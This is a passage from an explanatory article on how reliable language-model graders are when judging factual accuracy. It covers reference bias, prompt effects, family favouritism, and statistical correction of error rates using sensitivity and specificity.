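*Share of correct verdicts on science questions, where the false reference was a random answer of the same type.*

The problem was worst when the answer matched the false reference, so rejecting "1936" is the more likely mistake in the bridge example. That mistake would make a model that reports its sources accurately look worse than it is. When the false reference was something the grader already treated as true, its accuracy barely dropped, which suggests that the grader's own knowledge caused the problem.

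Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. *Verifiable by Construction* tells its grader not to use outside knowledge, but that instruction may not be enough for every model. GPT-5's small drop shows that some newer models are much less affected.

In a September 2026 study by Kochelka and colleagues, some lists contained true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some had names and dates swapped to make them false, and others described invented people and places. Kimi K3 rated sentences more generously than people did, by 0.35 points for true facts, 0.25 for invented ones and 0.16 for false ones. The gap between its ratings and people's was therefore 0.19 points wider for true facts than for false ones.

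That bias is larger than the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Kimi rated the models' sentences only 0.05 points less faithful when the claims they reported were false. DeepSeek's ratings of the same sentences differed by 0.18 points. If DeepSeek had been the only grader, the researchers could have concluded that models have real trouble reporting false claims faithfully.

Other results in the study suggest the graders were not simply giving higher ratings to sentences they judged true. When asked which sentences were true, Kimi labelled 44 per cent of the factual ones false, and DeepSeek labelled 45 per cent of the false ones factual. Kimi rated the sentences it labelled false 0.33 points lower than those it labelled true, but people's ratings of the same two groups differed by 0.57 points. If judging a sentence false had made Kimi rate it more harshly, the gap in Kimi's ratings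 should have been larger than the gap in people's.

The two studies may differ because Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts that models were unlikely to know, whereas *Judging Against the Reference* found the problem worst when the false reference named somebody famous. A grader is probably more likely to overrule an article that misdates the Golden Gate Bridge than one that misdates a village church.

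### The effect of the prompt and the model family

Small changes to a prompt can change a grader's verdicts. Kochelka and colleagues added one line telling the grader whether the facts were true, false or invented. With that line, DeepSeek changed 23.5 per cent of its ratings and agreed less with people. It also changed 11.1 per cent when the researchers reran the original prompt, so part of the difference was random. Kimi changed 11.1 per cent of its ratings with the new line and 8.9 per cent on a rerun of the original prompt.

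Adding worked examples to the prompt usually helps graders. Seo and colleagues added nine, which improved nearly every model they tested and raised o1's score from 85.4 to 88.7. The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. The FACTS Grounding prompt, for example, led GPT-4o to accept 98 per cent of unfaithful answers.

A grader may also favour answers from its own model family, which is why FACTS Grounding uses graders from three companies. A high score from a related grader does not prove favouritism, because the answers may be better. Suppose a Google grader passes 80 per cent of Gemini's answers and 70 per cent of GPT's, while people pass 76 and 72 per cent. The grader's pass rate is 4 points too high for Gemini and 2 points too low for GPT, so bias accounts for 6 of the 10 points between them.

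One of OpenAI's tests gives weak evidence against strong favouritism. When o3 graded long answers with web access, it found more than five times as many factual errors in its own answers as in gpt-5-thinking's. It may still have graded both too leniently, and a test with only OpenAI's models can't show how o3 would grade answers from Claude or Gemini.

### Correcting an error rate

If researchers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the rate it reports. The grader flags some wrong answers and some right ones, so:

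observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

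The grader in the first table flagged 10 per cent of the answers. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7 per cent. Of the 150 flagged answers, 80 (53 per cent) are wrong.

| True error rate | Rate the grader reports | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 14% |
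| 6.7% | 10.0% | 53% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 80% |
| 40% | 35.0% | 91% |

*Expected results for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.*

This grader overstates error rates below 20 per cent and understates those above, so it makes the gap between good and bad models look smaller than it is.

### Why it is hard to measure a 1 per cent error rate

A grader with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags 5 per cent of answers if none are wrong and 5.8 per cent if 1 per cent are wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know the false-alarm rate precisely. Suppose people confirm that 200 answers are right and the grader flags 10 of them. The false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 per cent, so if the grader then flags 5.8 per cent of answers in a study, the share that are actually wrong could be anywhere from zero to about 4 per cent.

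To measure a 1 per cent error rate to within half a percentage point using a grader, people would have to check about 13,000 correct answers just to estimate the grader's false-alarm rate. They could get the same precision without the grader by checking about 1,500 randomly chosen answers themselves.

The correction is more useful when errors are common. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 that flags 70 per cent of answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that about 200 human-checked answers would be enough to narrow the true rate to a range of 10 percentage points.

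A very low reported error rate limits the number of false alarms. OpenAI's grader flagged 0.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims, so no more than 0.8 per cent of the claims can be false alarms. But the grader could have missed many errors. If it had no false alarms and caught only one error in five, the true error rate would be 4 per cent.

The correction also magnifies errors in the observed rate, especially when the grader is weak. Because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a one-point error becomes 1.3 points for the grader in the example, 2 points for a grader as accurate as GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact, and 6.5 points for the best grader on FaithBench.

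*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human labels to correct the results of several models. Suppose models A and B are both wrong 6.7 per cent of the time, but the grader's specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, perhaps because B words its answers unusually. The grader would report error rates of 10 per cent for A and 14.7 per cent for B. If researchers corrected both with the specificity measured on A, B's estimated error rate would be 12.9 per cent, almost twice A's.

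### More graders or more human checks

One remedy is to use several graders and take the majority verdict. If three graders each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of correct answers, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would wrongly flag only 0.7 per cent. But language models tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

In the FaithJudge test, three graders had balanced accuracies of 73.2, 77.5 and 79.5 per cent, and their majority vote reached 80.7 per cent. If the graders had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have reached about 86 per cent. The best individual grader, o3-mini, beat the panel with 84.0 per cent. A panel can still be worth using to reduce favouritism towards one company's models. But a panel's verdicts also need checking, since the one in *XRAG* (2025), a test of question answering across languages, agreed with human graders at a kappa of only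 0.71.

Human review of the flagged answers removes false alarms. If people checked all 150 flagged answers in the first table, they would find the 80 real errors. They would also need to check some of the 1,350 answers that the grader passed to estimate how many errors it missed. A random sample of 270, a fifth of those answers, should contain about four missed errors, which suggests about 20 in all.

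The estimate is uncertain because the sample contains so few missed errors. The true error rate could plausibly be from 5.9 to 8.7 per cent. If people checked 420 randomly chosen answers without using the grader, the range would be wider, from about 4.7 to 9.5 per cent. At four minutes per answer, the average review time Seo and colleagues report, 420 checks would take one person 28 hours.

Publishing the grader's own error rates would take little extra work once people have checked the answers. Readers need the sensitivity and specificity, the number of human-checked answers behind them and, if possible, separate figures for each model tested. Jacovi and colleagues published how often each of their original FACTS Grounding graders made each kind of mistake, so readers can correct those graders' scores. For the GPT-5 grader, OpenAI published only the 75 per cent figure.
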